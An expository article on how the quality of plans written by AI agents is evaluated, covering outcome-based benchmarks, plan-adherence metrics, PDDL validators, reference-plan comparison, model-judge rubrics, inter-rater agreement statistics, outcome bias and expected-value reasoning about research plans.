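# Evaluating the quality of plans produced by AI agents

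## Plans, outcomes, and why agents are scored on outcomes

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database and responding to the results. Many agents begin by writing a plan of the steps they intend to take. Plan evaluation is the attempt to judge how good that plan is, separately from how the work turned out. It is a small part of agent testing. Most tests check only the end result, such as whether the code runs, the booking exists, or the answer matches the expected one.

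When a bank customer wants to dispute a card payment, an agent might plan to confirm the customer's identity, find the payment, read out the disclosures that the bank's rules require, and file the dispute. The executor is whatever carries out the plan, which may be the model that wrote it, another model, a person or an ordinary program. The trace is the record of messages, tool calls and tool results, in order, and the outcome is what exists at the end, here a dispute on file. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, includes a task of this kind. A program checks the bank's records and returns 1 if the dispute names the right transaction and matches the customer's facts, and 0 if not. An agent that skips the disclosures can still score 1, so the benchmark has a second grader for the process.

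A research plan sets out the hypotheses, methods, experiments, comparisons and resources for answering a research question. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan et al., 2025) gives an example from machine learning. The idea is to test whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse, produce useful answers. One plan is to train models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, apply several jailbreaks, and measure how far accuracy falls. The executor could be a group of researchers or an agent with a computing budget. The outcome is a finished study, but somebody has to decide whether the plan is worth running long before the study is finished.

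### Plan quality, plan adherence and outcome

Plan quality is how good a plan is for its goal, judged on what anyone could have known when it was written. A sensible travel plan does not become a bad one because the airline's staff go on strike the next morning. Plan adherence is how closely the executor's actions follow the stated plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where GPA stands for goal, plan and action, scores plan quality, plan adherence and goal fulfilment separately. The plan-quality score depends on whether the plan breaks the goal into the fewest workable subtasks and picks the best available tool for each. The adherence score depends only on whether the trace contains what the plan called for, so an agent can get full marks for following a plan that never addresses the user's request.

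Software repair offers the clearest cases in which the quality of a plan doesn't match the outcome. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes bugs reported in real open-source projects. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with further tests. The researchers ran four language models with this plan, with no plan, and with six altered versions of it. The runs include an example of each combination of plan and execution.

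| | Good execution | Bad execution |
|---|---|---|
| **Good plan** | The agent finds the faulty file, reproduces the bug with a test, edits the code, then tests and edits again. The bug is gone. | Given the same plan, the agent goes straight from reading the code to patching it, with no test before or after. The bug remains. |
| **Bad plan** | The plan puts the patch before the reproducing test. One model, Devstral-small, writes the test first anyway, and fixes only moderately fewer bugs than under the standard plan. | The plan leaves out the reproducing test. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, writes its tool calls as plain text, which the software cannot run. The run ends with no fix. |

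"Good execution" here means competent work, which in the lower left cell meant departing from the plan. A final score records only whether the bug is gone. In these four cases, it varies with the quality of execution (the columns) but not with the quality of the plan (the rows).

The cases are hand-picked, and on average the plan did matter. Success fell when Liu and colleagues removed the standard plan, and overall it fell further when they used a plan with a phase missing. The cells are also less distinct than the table suggests. DeepSeek-R1 produced its unusable tool calls on 349 of 497 bugs when the plan lacked the reproducing test, but it did the same on 413 bugs when the only change was a harmless final step summarizing the edits, so a fragile executor seems the likelier cause. How good a plan is also depends partly on which model carries it out. The reordered plan in the lower left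 cell was not bad for DeepSeek-V3, which fixed 196 bugs with it and 191 with the standard plan, a difference within the noise.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, make the general point that task success alone cannot separate a badly chosen plan from a well-chosen one that the agent abandoned. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, add further ingredients to the mixture: faulty tool calls, an unstable environment, and the agent's skill at recovering from errors. If a plan scores well and the run still fails, they suggest, the place to look is the execution. That inference needs a separate score for the plan, and a score for adherence does not supply one. The adherence measure that Liu and colleagues use shows why. It combines three fractions:

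- the share of the planned phases that appear in the trace;
- the share that first appear in the planned order;
- the share of all phases, planned or performed, that belong to the plan.

The overall score is their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. The agent in the upper right cell performed two of the four phases (0.5), did those two in order (also 0.5, because the divisor is still four) and did nothing extra (1). Its adherence is the cube root of 0.25, about 0.63, whether the plan was good or bad.

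One remedy is to run the agent with and without its plan and credit the plan with the difference, although this can understate the plan's influence if the agent would have made the same choice by default. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) showed this in *The Default Trap*. They gave agents tasks in which either of two records, A or B, could come first, with a plan that put one of them ahead. On retail customer-service tasks, one model read A first in 90.9% of runs under the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan, and 0.3% under the B-first plan. Deleting the A-first plan therefore changed the rate by only 6 percentage points, while swapping it for the B-first plan changed it by 91 points.

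Success rates were even less informative. When Li and colleagues let the agents finish whole tasks, plans changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 points compared with no plan, and every confidence interval for the retail and airline tasks included zero. This is partly because they chose tasks in which both orders were permissible. Still, it shows that a plan can almost completely control what an agent does while barely changing its success rate.

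### What agent benchmarks measure

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers or robots, sorts 64 benchmarks by what they report. Twenty-four report only the final result. Another 25 also report progress, cost or rule violations, but don't tie them to a specific ability of the agent. The remaining 15, a little under a quarter, include at least one measure that links performance to a specific ability, and planning is only one of those abilities.

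Most agent leaderboards rank systems by a single outcome score, such as the percentage of bug reports resolved on SWE-bench, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) mapped a selection of interactive benchmarks and found that many record the whole trace but use it only to decide whether the task succeeded. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) reached a similar view by grading 15 benchmarks from 0 to 2 on six aspects of agent behaviour. It gave WebArena and OSWorld, which test web and desktop tasks, partial credit for the agent's decisions and for its trace, because both matter to the task but the headline number is task success. The grades are the two researchers' own judgement, and nobody has independently replicated them.

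*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), another survey, describes a shift from pure success rates towards process signals such as completed subgoals and execution traces. This is compatible with the counts above, since new benchmarks can change faster than the stock of old ones. But process scores usually measure the run rather than the plan. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) lists two measures under planning, neither of which can be computed from the plan alone: progress rate, which compares the agent's actual path with the expected one, and step success rate, the percentage of planned steps that the agent executes successfully.

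### Why plans go unscored

The most obvious reason to score agents on outcomes is that outcomes are often easy to check. A test suite or a database query takes seconds and works the same way for every agent, whatever steps it took. These checks can be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound one: an agent should succeed at the task only if it has the ability under test, and the check should pass only if the agent succeeded. The second condition is easy to violate when the output is free-form text or code. Even so, whether a bug is gone is a factual question, and a benchmark's designers can repair a faulty test once somebody notices it.

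Plans are also hard to obtain. Some agents write none, and others keep theirs out of the trace; Jia and colleagues could score plans for only one of the three agents they studied. A plan may also change during the task. One design that Oota and colleagues tested carries out a single step, checks the result, and revises the rest of the plan if necessary. This makes it unclear which version an evaluator should score. The first may lack detail because it was sensible to explore before planning further, and the last uses information that was unavailable at the start. Jia and colleagues partly address this by having their judge assess whether each new plan deals with whatever prompted the change.

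Agents do not always follow their plans. Liu and colleagues describe plans in coding agents as only advisory, because nothing enforces the text in the prompt and its influence may fade as error messages and file contents accumulate after it. On three of the four benchmarks that Oota and colleagues used, fewer than half of the runs with a general-purpose executor kept to the declared plan. This gives developers a reason to question the value of grading plans, although departing from a plan is sometimes good judgement. GPT-5 mini, for example, tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug when the bug was easy and the report already contained enough to locate the fault, and it followed the plan more closely on hard bugs.

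Plans are also hard to judge because several different plans can be sound for one goal. Huang and colleagues point out, for instance, that two good plans for the same research idea may use different but comparable datasets. An evaluator who compares every plan with a single reference plan (a plan accepted as good) will mark down sound alternatives. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this with a rule that departing from the reference is not in itself an error, as long as the alternative is feasible and respects the task's constraints.

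Many goals also have no answer key. A bug fix can be checked against tests, and the handling of a dispute against the customer's facts, but a research plan has nothing comparable until someone runs the study. Even then, the result doesn't show how other plans would have turned out. Published papers can serve as an answer key, but the model may have seen the paper in training and be recalling its plan rather than making one.

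Developers could require agents to print their plans and log every revision, and a stricter executor can enforce a plan's structure. The lack of an answer key is a more serious obstacle, and it affects research plans most.

### Why demand for plan scores is growing

Scoring agents on outcomes is tolerable when a task takes five minutes, because an evaluator can run the agent and check the result. Research tasks can now run for days, so an evaluator who relies on the outcome may wait days to learn that the plan was poor. Huang and colleagues note that scientists already have more promising ideas than they can pursue, and that turning one idea into a testable plan can take many days or even weeks. Agents that produce plans quickly would increase the number of studies waiting for someone to run them.

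A single outcome is not enough to judge a plan either, because the same agent can get different results on the same task. Without a plan, DeepSeek-V3 fixed 23 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan, but when Liu and colleagues repeated the runs, the advantage held consistently for only 4 of them. Rerunning a bug fix takes little time, but other tasks take days. If a laboratory has five candidate plans for a study that takes an agent four days, running each plan three times would take 60 days of agent time. An expert could read all five plans in an afternoon, and a trustworthy score based on the plans themselves would save most of the agent time.

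### How researchers measure agreement

When there is no answer key, researchers often test a plan score by checking whether independent judges give the plan the same score. The judges may be experts or language models prompted to score another model's work (model judges), and they often use a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. Researchers commonly use four statistics to measure how well the judges agree.

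Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same mark. In the study by Huang and colleagues, two people answered yes-or-no rubric questions about 30 research plans and agreed on 88.4% of them. The figure flatters the judges, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

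A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge says yes. Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.768, which corresponds to 88.4% agreement if chance agreement is 50%, since (0.884 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.768. If both judges had said yes to nine questions in ten, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance, and the same 88.4% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.36. In a study by Oota and colleagues, two annotators judging whether agents had kept to their plans reached a kappa of 0.35.

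Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement corrected for chance. It works with any number of judges, allows for missing marks, and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For example, if the average difference, on the researchers' chosen distance measure, is 0.5 between marks for the same plan and 2 between marks paired at random, alpha is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Jia and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.77 for repeated runs of the same model judges on the same traces, which measures how consistent each judge is but not whether its marks are correct.

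Correlation, usually written r, measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). Differences in level don't affect it. If an expert gives three plans 1, 2 and 3 and a model judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, r is 1 although the two never agree on a mark. The two sets don't need to use the same scale, so correlation can also compare plan scores with outcomes. The strongest correlation Oota and colleagues found between judged plan quality and task success on simulated household tasks was 0.181. Squaring r gives the share of variation in one quantity that a linear relation with the other accounts for, which here is about 3%.

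## Plans that can be checked against a formal model or a reference plan

Classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, gives plan quality an exact meaning. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and a goal is a set of facts to bring about. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before anyone can take it), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost. If a state s contains all the preconditions of an action a, taking the action produces a new state:

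s′ = (s minus the facts that a makes false) plus the facts that a makes true

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is executed and the final state satisfies the goal. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and the best plan is the lowest-cost valid one.

Planning researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) illustrates PDDL with a truck that takes a package from Paris to London. In a slightly longer version of that example, the truck starts in Lille, the package is in Paris, and roads connect Paris to Lille and Lille to London. The goal is to have the package in London and the truck back in Lille.

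| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive from Lille to Paris | Truck in Lille, road to Paris | Truck in Paris, package in Paris |
| 2. Load the package in Paris | Truck in Paris, package in Paris | Truck in Paris, package on truck |
| 3. Drive from Paris to Lille | Truck in Paris, road to Lille | Truck in Lille, package on truck |
| 4. Drive from Lille to London | Truck in Lille, road to London | Truck in London, package on truck |
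| 5. Unload the package in London | Truck in London, package on truck | Truck in London, package in London |
| 6. Drive from London to Lille | Truck in London, road to Lille | Truck in Lille, package in London |

The last state contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid. If every action has a cost of 1, the plan's total cost is 6, which is the minimum because the truck needs four drives to visit both cities and return, and must also load and unload once.

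If the planner omits the loading step, the truck still gets to Paris, back to Lille and on to London, because driving requires only a truck and a road. Two drives after the missing step, the plan fails at its fourth action, unloading, because the package is not on the truck.

### Validators, costs and preferences

A plan validator is a program that performs this check. VAL, a widely used validator for PDDL, simulates the plan one action at a time and stops at the first unmet precondition. It does not need a reference plan, so it accepts any valid plan, including one nobody had thought of. Checking is much easier than planning, because the validator follows one sequence of actions while a planner must search among many.

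Validity is pass-or-fail. The International Planning Competition, in which researchers enter rival planning programs, therefore also scores cost in its track for plans that need not be optimal:

score = cost of the best known plan / cost of the submitted plan

An invalid or missing plan scores 0. Suppose a second delivery plan unloads the package in Lille on the way to London and then loads it again. It is valid but has 8 actions where 6 suffice, so it scores 6/8 = 0.75. The plan with the forgotten loading step has 5 actions but scores 0 because it is invalid. On harder tasks, the best possible plan may be unknown, so a plan that scores 1 today will score less if somebody later finds a better one.

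PDDL also allows soft preferences, which are conditions that a plan may violate in return for a penalty. Suppose the truck's return to Lille is a preference with a penalty of 3 rather than part of the goal. Stopping in London then gives a total of 5 + 3 = 8, and driving back gives a lower total of 6, so the return trip is the better plan. With a penalty of 0.5, stopping in London gives only 5.5 and becomes the better plan. Preferences allow exact scoring of trade-offs, but somebody has to set the penalties, and the validator cannot check whether they are sensible or whether the model matches the world. If the road out of Lille is closed and the model leaves out closures, the validator will pass a plan that no driver could carry out.

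### How language models do on planning tests

*PlanBench* (2022) applied tests of this kind to language models. In its first results, GPT-4 failed most of the test cases from Blocksworld, a domain in which the planner moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld disguises the names of the actions and facts, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that ordinary language models had consistently done badly on this variant. It also compared a conventional planner with OpenAI's o1 models, an early family trained to reason at length before answering.

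Newer models do much better, but their results vary in odd ways. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on four sets of PlanBench problems. Gemini-3-flash, working alone, solved between 96.8% and 99.2% of each set. GPT-5.4 solved between 7.3% and 49.3%, averaging about 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be that much worse at planning than GPT-5-mini, so something else probably affected the scores, perhaps how long each model reasoned before answering.

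The marking was also less exact than a validator's, because GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a labelled answer. When La Malfa and colleagues had it mark the same GPT-5.4 outputs three times, the success rate on a task varied by 6.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 12. This variation is too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash, but it would obscure many smaller differences between models.

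Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check plans for harder problems than PlanBench's. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 actions, compared with at most 5 blocks and 16 actions in PlanBench. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a recent planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360, compared with 234 for the strongest conventional planner, which had 30 minutes per task on modest hardware. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

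When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks and GPT-5 solved 152. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the domains from their structure alone, so memory of similar problems may have helped there. But on the four domains it never identified, it solved only 7 fewer tasks in total after the renaming.

These figures include all valid plans, regardless of cost. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, even though part of a stack might already have been correct. Such a plan counts as a success here but could score much lower on the competition's cost ratio. The evidence that language models can produce valid plans is therefore stronger than the evidence that they produce efficient ones.

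*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) also aims to measure efficiency. Its tasks come from the crafting screen of Minecraft, a video game in which players combine materials into objects. To make a green bed, for example, an agent smelts a cactus into green dye, moves the dye and a white bed into the crafting grid, and moves the finished bed to its inventory. For each solvable task, *Plancraft* compares the agent's sequence of actions with an efficient one from a handcrafted planner. The planner searches over recipes rather than individual moves, so it does not always find the shortest sequence, and an agent that groups several moves into one can occasionally find a shorter one.

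In *Plancraft*, 17% of the tasks are impossible because the researchers removed a key material from the inventory. The agent succeeds on these only by declaring that the task can't be done. The cost ratio can't score that answer because there is no valid plan whose cost could be the numerator. Agents may also give up on solvable tasks, so Dagan and colleagues score the declarations with F1. This is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's declarations that were right and the share of the impossible tasks that it caught. The language models they tested in 2024 struggled with the benchmark overall.

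### Partial credit for invalid plans

A validator rejects a plan with one error just as it rejects a nonsensical one. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, proposed several measures of how close an invalid plan comes to working. The simplest is the share of the plan's actions that an executor could carry out before the first violation. The delivery plan without a loading step scores 3/5 = 0.6, because three of its five actions work before the unloading fails.

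Few of the invalid plans in the study were close to valid. In its latest version, which uses eight models run between June and September 2026, 58.3% of invalid plans failed at the first action. Plans contained an average of 3.55 executable actions, while optimal plans averaged 9.47 actions. The researchers conclude that the models were often producing plausible-looking actions without tracking the state.

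These results may not reflect the models' planning ability in general. They leave out 5,479 of the 16,000 requested plans, which never arrived or were unreadable. The results also depended heavily on the type of prompt. On the larger Blocksworld problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90% with a PDDL prompt and 90% with an English prompt designed to make it track the state, but none with two plainer English prompts, one with a solved example and one without. The average for all eight models with those two plainer prompts was also zero. Yet Opus 4.8 solved every three-block problem with the same kinds of prompt. A drop this steep and uniform may come from a mismatch between the prompts and the software that reads the answers.

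A comparison with Corrêa and colleagues' results supports the same conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 46% of the problems for which Armony and colleagues had a usable plan, but 68% of Corrêa and colleagues' competition-style tasks, where the prompt included the full PDDL description, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Both groups used VAL, so the validator is unlikely to explain the difference. An exact check can show that a plan is invalid, but not whether the model planned badly or misunderstood the problem.

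### Comparing a plan with a reference plan

Many goals have no formal model, so an evaluator may compare the plan with a reference plan instead. One way is to draw each plan as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow wherever one step needs the output of another. Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes, such as adding or deleting a node or an arrow, that turns one graph into the other. Semantic similarity measures how close the step descriptions are in meaning, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

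Neither measure checks whether the plan works. For example, we can compare plans with the six-step delivery plan by counting missing and extra actions. The plan without a loading step differs by one action and the valid eight-step plan differs by two, so the plan that can't succeed gets the better score.

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) damaged 200 reference plans to produce 1,150 faulty ones, then asked a language model to repair each one using written feedback. One type of repair was to merge two parallel steps. When the model saw only the part of the plan that needed this repair, the repaired plans had an average semantic similarity of 0.987 to the reference, but only 2% of those for maths problems led to the right answer. When the model rewrote the whole plan, similarity was 0.993 and accuracy on the maths problems was 76%. The researchers did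 not measure accuracy on other problems.

Two conditions that differed by only 0.006 in similarity thus differed by 74 percentage points in accuracy. A step can lose an input it needs while the step descriptions stay almost the same. Graph edit distance separated these two conditions better (1.755 against 0.375), but it was not reliable either. For merging two consecutive steps, showing the model only the part that needed repair gave an average distance of 0.27 and an accuracy of 86%, while having it write a list of edits to the whole plan gave a distance of 0.30 but an accuracy of only 37%. The comparison is a little rough because some of the similarity and distance averages also cover problems other than maths.

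### Seven metrics for contact-centre plans

An evaluator can also use the reference to mark separate aspects of a plan. Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026), in *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, did this for plans that answer business questions about customer calls. Each step of a plan queries a database, searches call transcripts, or has a language model combine earlier results, and it lists the earlier steps on which it depends. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gives the plan a mark m between 0 and 1 on each of seven metrics. Each metric has a weight w, and the total is

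score = 100 × (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₇m₇)

The four effectiveness metrics have a combined weight of 0.7, and the three efficiency metrics have a combined weight of 0.3. The table gives the maximum mark for each metric and the average marks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest total of the 14 models.

| Metric | What it checks | Maximum | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool–prompt alignment | Each step uses the right tool for its instruction | 20 | 15.32 |
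| Format | Software can read the plan | 20 | 18.46 |
| Step executability | Each step is a single operation | 15 | 12.61 |
| Query adherence | Perfect execution would answer the whole question | 15 | 12.60 |
| Dependencies | Each step lists the earlier steps it needs, and no others | 10 | 9.78 |
| Redundancy | No step repeats work | 10 | 8.97 |
| Tool-usage completeness | The plan uses both database and transcripts where both help | 10 | 7.07 |
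| Total | | 100 | 84.8 |

The reference plans came from a loop in which GPT-4o criticized each step of a draft and then edited it, and human experts checked the final version. Within the 0.7 and 0.3 budgets, the researchers chose weights that made scores rise across the last three plans in each series. The loop never ran any of the plans, so a high score means that a plan resembles what GPT-4o and the experts thought best, which may not be what produces the best answers.

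Nathan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the judge matches the steps of the plan to those of the reference and computes F1, which is twice the number of matched steps divided by the total number of steps in the two plans. A score above 95% is rated "extremely good", above 85% "very good", above 75% "good" and above 60% "acceptable". Three lower ratings cover the remaining scores.

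The two methods rank different models first, even though they use the same judge and the same references, so the choice of formula alone can change which model comes out best. With the prompt that gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet its score of 84.8, only 30% of its plans reached the top two ratings on step matching, compared with 46% of GPT-4o's. The highest step-matching result across both prompts was o3-mini's 49.75%.

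### How a sound but different plan loses marks

One of the reference plans answers a request to compare two quality scores, for professionalism and for resolution procedures. The request covers only unresolved calls in which the customer's mood went from negative to positive. The plan has six steps:

1. Get the unresolved calls from the database.
2. Search their transcripts for calls in which the mood improved.
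3. Extract the identifiers of those calls.
4. Get their scores for resolution procedures from the database.
5. Get their scores for professionalism from the database.
6. Compare the two sets of scores.

Suppose another plan combines steps 4 and 5 into one request for both scores, and the database tool can handle it. The plan reaches the same answer from the same data with one fewer request. If the judge decides that the combined step matches neither original, there are 4 matched steps and F1 is 8/11, or about 73%. The plan is then only "acceptable", three ratings below the top. If the judge counts the combined step as a match for one of the originals, F1 is 10/11, or about 91%, and the plan is "very good". The plan's graph edit distance from the reference is at least 3, because it has one fewer node and two fewer arrows. It may also lose marks for step executability if the judge doesn't consider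 a request for two scores a single operation.

Using several references helps only partly. Armony and colleagues generated five low-cost valid plans for each problem and compared the model's plan with the most similar one. In an elevator-control domain, 97% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans were valid, but they averaged only 0.68 out of 1 for matching the reference's actions. The choice of reference also affected the study's overall score, which gives invalid plans credit for resembling a valid one. Replacing the five references with a single optimal plan raised the average score on the larger Blocksworld problems from 0.43 to 0.73, although the success rate stayed at 30%.

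They defend the overall score because it correlates with their other measures slightly better than the success rate does (0.628 against 0.598). This is weak support, because several of those measures share components with the score. To their credit, they score valid plans only on length, so a valid plan doesn't lose marks on the overall score for taking a different route.

Reference answers can also contain arbitrary conventions. La Malfa and colleagues inspected Natural Plan, a benchmark of everyday scheduling problems, and found calendar tasks with several valid solutions but only one labelled answer. In its trip-planning tasks, the labelled answers count a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city being left, and lost marks. Sun and colleagues' rule that differing from the reference is not in itself an error would help here, but the judge would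 then have to decide independently whether the alternative works.

### What research plans lack

A validator needs a known action model and a fixed goal, and a similarity score needs a complete reference plan. Research plans partly meet the validator's requirements. For the jailbreak study from *Idea2Plan*, it is fairly easy to check that the harmless questions have known answers, that the budget covers the training runs, and that no step uses a model before an earlier step has produced it. Nathan and colleagues check the order of steps with a small program that rejects any plan in which a step depends on a later one.

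The effects of the actions are harder to specify. Nobody can write down beforehand how much each jailbreak will reduce accuracy, because the study is meant to find that out. When an action has several possible results, a plan's worth is its expected value over those results rather than a single cost.

The goal is also more likely to change than "package in London". If the refusal training turned out to damage the models' accuracy, the researchers might sensibly decide to investigate that first. Dividing the lowest known cost by the plan's cost could give a worse study a higher score, because a cheaper study may produce weaker evidence.

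A published paper can serve as a reference, but it describes only the route the researchers took, usually without the attempts they abandoned. It does not list other routes that would have worked. A rubric is a looser reference that lists what a good plan should contain and leaves the rest open. Graders using one don't have to penalize every difference from the published study, but the rubric's writers have to decide which parts of that study were essential and which were just one reasonable choice.

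## What makes a research plan good before its results are known

To decide which parts of a published study were essential, the writers of a rubric need some idea of what makes a research plan good. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, a plan's worth is an average over its possible results. The ex ante value of a plan (the Latin means "from before") is its expected utility:

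V = P(r₁) × U(r₁) + P(r₂) × U(r₂) + …

The possible results are r₁, r₂ and so on. P(r) is the probability of result r if a particular executor follows the plan, given the information available when the planner wrote it. U(r) is the utility of r, or how good it is after subtracting the costs. A different executor or different information can change V even if the text of the plan stays the same.

"Available" information includes facts that the planner overlooked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism gives the example of Bob, who feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that it is rotten. He did not foresee that they would get sick, but he easily could have. An agent that plans a study without searching for earlier work makes a similar mistake. Its plan may be reasonable given what it knew, but is still poor if a five-minute search would have found the answer.

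### Outcome bias

People find it hard to judge a decision on this basis once they know how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

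Across the matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and lower 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they should take outcomes into account, and seven said no. Four of them also said they had not done so, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. A later experiment made this suspicion less likely by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision received an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, the average was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so the result of the option he turned down also affected the rating.

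Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated decisions that ended in success 1.78 on average and those that ended in failure 0.68. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did, both large effects.

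The replication gives less support to the idea that people make this mistake against their own principles. Most participants thought that the outcome *should* count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale, so they may have had a different idea of a good decision. The 44 people who said it should not count still rated successes 0.64 standard deviations higher, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Aiyer and colleagues made everyone answer a question about the outcome before rating the decision, which may have enlarged the effect.

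FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this one replication and counts it as successful. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* tested a related finding, outcome bias in judgements of how ethical a decision was, and its main analysis did not confirm the original result.

The bias may extend to research. In a 2010 experiment described by Aiyer and colleagues, Emerson and colleagues sent peer reviewers one of two versions of a fabricated manuscript that differed only in the results. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with positive results. One remedy is registered reports, in which a journal judges a study before the results exist. Graders of old research plans should likewise avoid learning the studies' results.

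### How counting successes can favour the worse plan

A simple count of successes can misjudge plans even when nobody is biased. Suppose that a research direction succeeds with probability 0.3, costs 40 to pursue, and pays 100 if it succeeds. Plan B pursues it at once, so its ex ante value is

0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10

Plan A starts with a pilot study, which costs 5 and is right 80% of the time whether or not the direction would succeed. The researchers continue only if the pilot is positive. The probability of a positive pilot followed by success is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. They therefore pay for the full study 38% of the time, and the plan's value is

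0.24 × 100 − 0.38 × 40 − 5 = 3.8

The table shows what a laboratory could expect if it followed each plan on 100 such directions.

| | Plan A (pilot first) | Plan B (full study at once) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pilots | 500 | 0 |
| Full studies | 38, costing 1,520 | 100, costing 4,000 |
| Successes | 24, paying 2,400 | 30, paying 3,000 |
| Net result | +380 | −1,000 |

Plan B would rank first on a leaderboard of success rates, by 30% to 24%, but it loses 10 per direction on average, while Plan A gains 3.8. Plan A misses six successes because its pilots give wrong results, but it also avoids 62 full studies, most of which would have failed.

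Comparing net results instead of successes ranks the plans correctly over many directions, but the result from a single direction can still be misleading. Plan B does better than Plan A when the direction succeeds (30% of the time), because Plan A loses at least the resources used by the pilot. Plan B also does better when the direction fails but the pilot gives a false positive (14%). Plan B is the worse plan, but it therefore does better in 44% of single comparisons.

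### Null results and the value of information

Most runs of Plan A end with a negative pilot and nothing to publish, but stopping there saves the money that the rest of the plan would have cost. The value of information is the amount by which it raises the expected value of the best decision. Without a pilot, the best decision is to drop the direction, which has a value of 0. A free pilot would raise the expected value to 24 − 15.2 = 8.8, so the researchers should pay up to 8.8 for it. A pilot that was always right would be worth 18.

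A pilot that is right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing. A positive result would raise the chance of success from 30% to 39%, which is still too low to justify a study that costs 40 and pays 100, so the researchers would drop the direction whatever the pilot found. This illustrates a standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it only if it might change what the decision-maker does. The theorem assumes that people interpret the information correctly, which researchers attached to a hypothesis may not do.

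A failed full study can also be valuable. Suppose each clear failure stops another laboratory from spending 40 on the same direction, and we count that saving as part of the plan's value. Plan B fails 70% of the time, so its value rises by 28, from −10 to 18. Plan A's full studies fail only 14% of the time, so its value rises by 5.6, from 3.8 to 9.4, and Plan B becomes the better plan. If negative pilots were also convincing enough to warn others off, Plan A would be ahead again. The value of a null result depends on who can use it and how much it should convince them.

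An experiment is most informative when rival hypotheses predict different results. In the jailbreak study described earlier, a fall in accuracy might mean that the jailbreaks damaged the model's answers or that the refusal training did. If a fall is 90% likely under both hypotheses, the experiment will probably show a fall, but the result won't change the odds between the two explanations.

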